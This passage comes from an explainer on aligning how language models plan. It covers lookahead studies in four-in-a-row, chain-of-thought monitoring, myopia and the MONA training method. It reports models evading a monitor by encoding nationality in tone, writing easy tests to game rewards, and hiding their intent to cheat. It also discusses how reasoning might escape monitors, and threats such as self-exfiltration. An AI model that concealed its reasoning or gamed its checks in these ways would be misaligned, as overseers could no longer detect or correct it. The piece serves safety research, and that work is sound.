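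Such a reward would need accurate values for the edited positions, which are easy to get in a small board game but hard to get elsewhere. Rewarding what a model writes could also weaken oversight. And a model might learn to respond to edited lines but still ignore its own, so researchers would have to test it on new positions with unedited lines.

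## What does this mean for aligning how models plan?

Training models to act on their lookahead would make them plan more like skilled people. It would not necessarily make them safer, because "aligning" a model's planning can mean getting it to plan the way people do, or getting its plans to serve what people intend and keeping those plans open to inspection.

*Tasks for aligning human and machine planning* (Bas van Opheusden and Wei Ji Ma, 2019) uses "aligning" in the first sense and discusses tasks on which researchers can study both kinds of planning. Chen and colleagues use human planning as their reference point too, but they expect that training models to plan more like humans will also make their reasoning traces easier to oversee.

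A planner can meet either aim without the other. A fraudster plans as other people do, but the plan harms everyone else involved. A route-finding program compares far more routes than a driver could, but the route it picks leads where the driver asked to go, and the driver can check it on a map.

### When is human planning a good standard?

Human planning is a useful standard when people have to work alongside a system. Suppose a model and a person are organising a conference together. If the model plans about as far ahead as the person and checks for the same kinds of problem, the person can guess its next step and will notice when it does something odd.

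Human planning is an imperfect standard for the quality of a model's plans. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition* (2020) describes how people cope with problems that are too large to search. They limit how far ahead they look, drop unpromising paths and use quick estimates to guide the search. These habits save effort, but dropping unpromising paths can make someone miss a plan that starts badly and ends well. People also overlook patterns and ignore randomness, and models should not copy these errors.

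People stop looking ahead partly because thinking takes time and effort, so copying how *far* they look would also miss the reason for their limit. If a person needs a minute to examine a line of play and a program needs a millisecond, the program should look much further.

Humans also have no single planning depth for models to copy. Beginners barely look past their own move, while practised players look several plies ahead. Chen and colleagues point out that the models match neither group, because their written deliberation resembles an expert's but they choose moves like beginners.

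### When the model doesn't act on the plan it wrote

For the second aim, the most practical method at present is to read what models write. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's trace and flags anything suspicious. Developers can then block the model's action, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely.

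Unused lookahead can mislead such a monitor in two ways. First, it can cause a needless alarm. Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers writes out six steps for giving itself more access, then installs a routine update because that has the best immediate result. The monitor raises an alarm about a plan that had no effect on the choice. Second, it can give false reassurance. Suppose the agent is about to delete a folder and writes that nothing will be lost because the nightly backup holds a copy. If its choice depends only on the disk being full, it would also delete the folder on a machine with no backup.

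Four-in-a-row gives a rough idea of how often a reader might be misled. Chen and colleagues found that when minimax and the myopic rule predicted different moves, only the myopic rule was right on 1,236 turns, and only minimax was right on 512. These turns make up less than a fifth of the 9,696 traces, so the two rules were usually both right or both wrong. On the turns where only one was right, though, a reader who trusted the long lines would have been wrong more than twice as often as right.

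The shorter passages were much more informative. Deleting everything about the chosen move often changed the move. When Chen and colleagues restored only the passages about the move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in just 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper lines as well lowered that rate by at most 2.1 percentage points. Knowing which moves a model had listed also helped predict its choice, especially if it had listed only a few. A monitor for these models should therefore give more weight to the list of options and the brief verdicts than to the long forecasts.

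Boppana and colleagues explain the general problem using the philosopher Paul Grice's argument that conversation works because speakers try to be informative and relevant. If a person describes five moves of play, listeners normally assume that those moves mattered. A monitor reads a trace as a cooperative listener would, but ordinary training does little to reward a model for being a cooperative speaker.

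### Does a model have to write down a dangerous plan?

Korbak and colleagues give a reason to expect traces to be most useful when the potential harm is greatest. A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, so a long series of steps that each depend on the last must pass through the text, which acts as the model's working memory. The researchers think the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, would probably require this kind of planning.

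They call this the *necessity* of thinking out loud, and distinguish it from a *propensity* to do so. Models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to, and monitors catch some misbehaviour by reading it. But a propensity can disappear, for example if a model learns that somebody is reading its traces.

The four-in-a-row result is compatible with the argument from necessity, because the models could choose a move without their long lines and chose as if the lines weren't there. A system that carried out a hard ten-step plan could not have ignored its intermediate results in the same way. The experiments on latent planning support the argument, because most models failed to discover plans of more than about five steps without writing out the steps. Xu and colleagues conclude that, if such limits hold more widely, developers may have to teach models complex strategies explicitly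 or models may have to write them out.

One gap in the argument is that some harm doesn't need a long plan. An agent that gives itself a little more access each time a missing permission blocks its work could end up controlling a whole system without ever writing down a plan to do so. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that a model could write out harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays in its activations. A model could also give ordinary words a private meaning, though they consider this unlikely by default in models that learned to write from human text.

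### How long will traces stay readable?

Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's behaviour by reading its trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) splits part of it into legibility (whether a reader can follow the trace) and coverage (whether the trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Neither directly measures unused lookahead, because a clear and complete trace can still include long lines of play that did not affect the answer.

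OpenAI has published some of its monitorability tests and added results for several older models to their system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. It treats monitoring as one of several layers of protection, so that the system is still protected if one layer fails.

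The trend isn't reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text and infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the argument from necessity, but it would also make a good record on hard tasks weak evidence that a model can be monitored on easy ones.

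A change in architecture could weaken the argument. Astra uses looped transformers, which can run the same layers several times before writing a token. This lets them do more sequential computation without writing text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because they feared other companies would take the technique further until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

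Korbak and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers weigh monitorability when they choose an architecture. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They would consider a small loss of monitorability justified if it came with a dramatic improvement in alignment.

### Would a shortsighted system be safer?

If long plans make a system dangerous, shortsightedness, or myopia, might make it safer. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has written much of the case for this idea. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), he and four colleagues consider a system that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue a different goal later. This strategy makes sense only if the system's goal extends beyond the current round of training, so a system whose goal ended with its present answer would gain nothing from it.

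The opposing argument is that a system that can't foresee later consequences can't foresee harm either. An agent that looks only one step ahead will see that deleting a folder frees up space, but not that somebody will need the folder next week. Good intentions won't stop it from deleting the folder, because it doesn't foresee the harm.

Hubinger's argument is about what a system is trying to achieve, while the objection is about how far ahead it can look, so they concern different kinds of shortsightedness.

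| | Goal covers only the near term | Goal covers the long term |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks a short way ahead** | A thermostat | A beginner who wants to win at chess but checks only the next move |
| **Looks a long way ahead** | A builder who knows a cheap repair will fail in five years, but only wants to be paid this week | A chess master playing to win |

The four-in-a-row models are like the beginner, because their task was to win the whole game but they chose as if they could see only one move ahead. Their myopia therefore provides none of the protection that Hubinger had in mind. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues draw the same distinction mathematically with two discount factors, one for how much later rewards really count and one for how far ahead the agent plans.

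A system that searches only a few steps ahead can still act on long-range aims. Schultz and colleagues' chess network played well even without search, because its quick estimates already reflected how games tend to end. Similarly, an agent could learn from experience that gaining access to more systems usually helps it succeed, and then seek that access without planning.

### Shortsighted training with farsighted approval

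In *MONA* (short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to build a system that can see far ahead but has no incentive to set up later rewards. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They are most concerned with hacks that take several steps, because an early step can look harmless while preparing for a later one.

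Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a, in state s, with the highest total of present and expected future rewards:

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\Big]$$

MONA removes the future rewards and replaces them with an overseer's judgement:

$$r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later, which must be made without observing what happens. The system can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see why those steps would help. Farquhar and colleagues say that the system may "know" how to carry out a hack but won't "care" about the reward it would bring at a later step.

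In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan from the rewrite alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time.

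With ordinary training, the model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey the nationality through its tone. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the model described this in its rewrite as a very low debt-to-income ratio, but when only her nationality was changed to English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. Changing only the nationalities in the applications made the model's decisions much worse, which confirmed that it was using them.

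The MONA model received the same scores, but the reward for the final decision no longer affected how it learned to rewrite. Slanting the tone brought it no reward, so it didn't learn to. Its decisions were about as good as they could be without using the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

The approval has to be independent of real outcomes. In one variation, the researchers scored each rewrite by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether the copy made the right decision. The slanted tone came back because it influenced the copy too.

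A system trained with MONA will not learn an excellent strategy that its overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, and it gives the system a reason to mislead the overseer to win approval. Reward is not the only source of a model's behaviour, so a model whose developers give it a lasting character might pursue long-term aims that this training never rewarded. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for existing systems and proposed it for much more capable ones.

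MONA also addresses only part of the objection about foresight. It protects people from strategies they don't understand, but even if the system can foresee a harm, training gives it a reason to avoid that harm only if the overseer foresees it too.

### Should training reward the use of lookahead?

Chen and colleagues propose rewarding models for using deep lookahead, which would move training in the other direction. In games, this could plausibly make traces more faithful and easier to monitor, as they expect. If a model's move depended on the replies it wrote down, a reader could follow the lines, predict the move and find the mistake when the move was bad.

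Games are unusual because the goal is exact. AlphaGo's strange move was safe to reward because winning at Go was exactly what its designers wanted. For most other work, the reward only approximates what people want, and a system that looks further ahead can find more ways to exploit the difference. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model wrote its own tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which its later code could pass without solving the problem. Easy tests increase the reward only at the second step, so a model that ignored that step would have gained nothing by writing them.

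The same lookahead would help a well-directed system notice that somebody needs the folder it is about to delete. So the effect of rewarding lookahead depends heavily on the system's goal. It would be sensible to reward it first on tasks where the goal is precise and mistakes are easy to undo.

The other risk comes from rewarding or penalising what the model writes in its trace. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model in training for revealing in its trace that it intended to cheat. They reported in 2025 that, under strong enough pressure, the model continued to cheat but stopped revealing the intention. A reward for traces that appear to use lookahead could similarly teach the model to write "because White would reply at (0,2), I choose (1,4)" after it had already chosen (1,4) for another reason.

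Rewarding a model for text that looks like lookahead would put direct pressure on what it writes. Another option is to edit a reply in the trace and reward the model for changing its move when it should. This grades the move rather than the text, which is probably safer, but it doesn't remove all the pressure. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewards for a model's final output can also change its traces, because the same parameters often produce both. They add that a length penalty, the obvious remedy for pointless lookahead, could make a model leave out important steps.

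OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid grading traces during reinforcement learning, but the company has sometimes graded them by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of several cases in which the language models that score training transcripts could see the traces. OpenAI found little sign that this had damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure of this kind would damage monitorability.

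Keeping graders away from traces may not be enough to keep the traces monitorable. In the loan experiment, the researchers once reversed the monitor's score by mistake, so the model earned *more* for mentioning nationality. With ordinary training, it still hid the nationality in its tone. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, and that the reward for correct decisions then taught it to pass the information on covertly. The task was small and artificial, and the hidden signal was in a rewritten document, not a private trace, but the result suggests that a model can learn to conceal what it uses even when nobody penalises it for being open. Anyone who trains models to rely on their written lookahead would need to test monitorability before and after that training.
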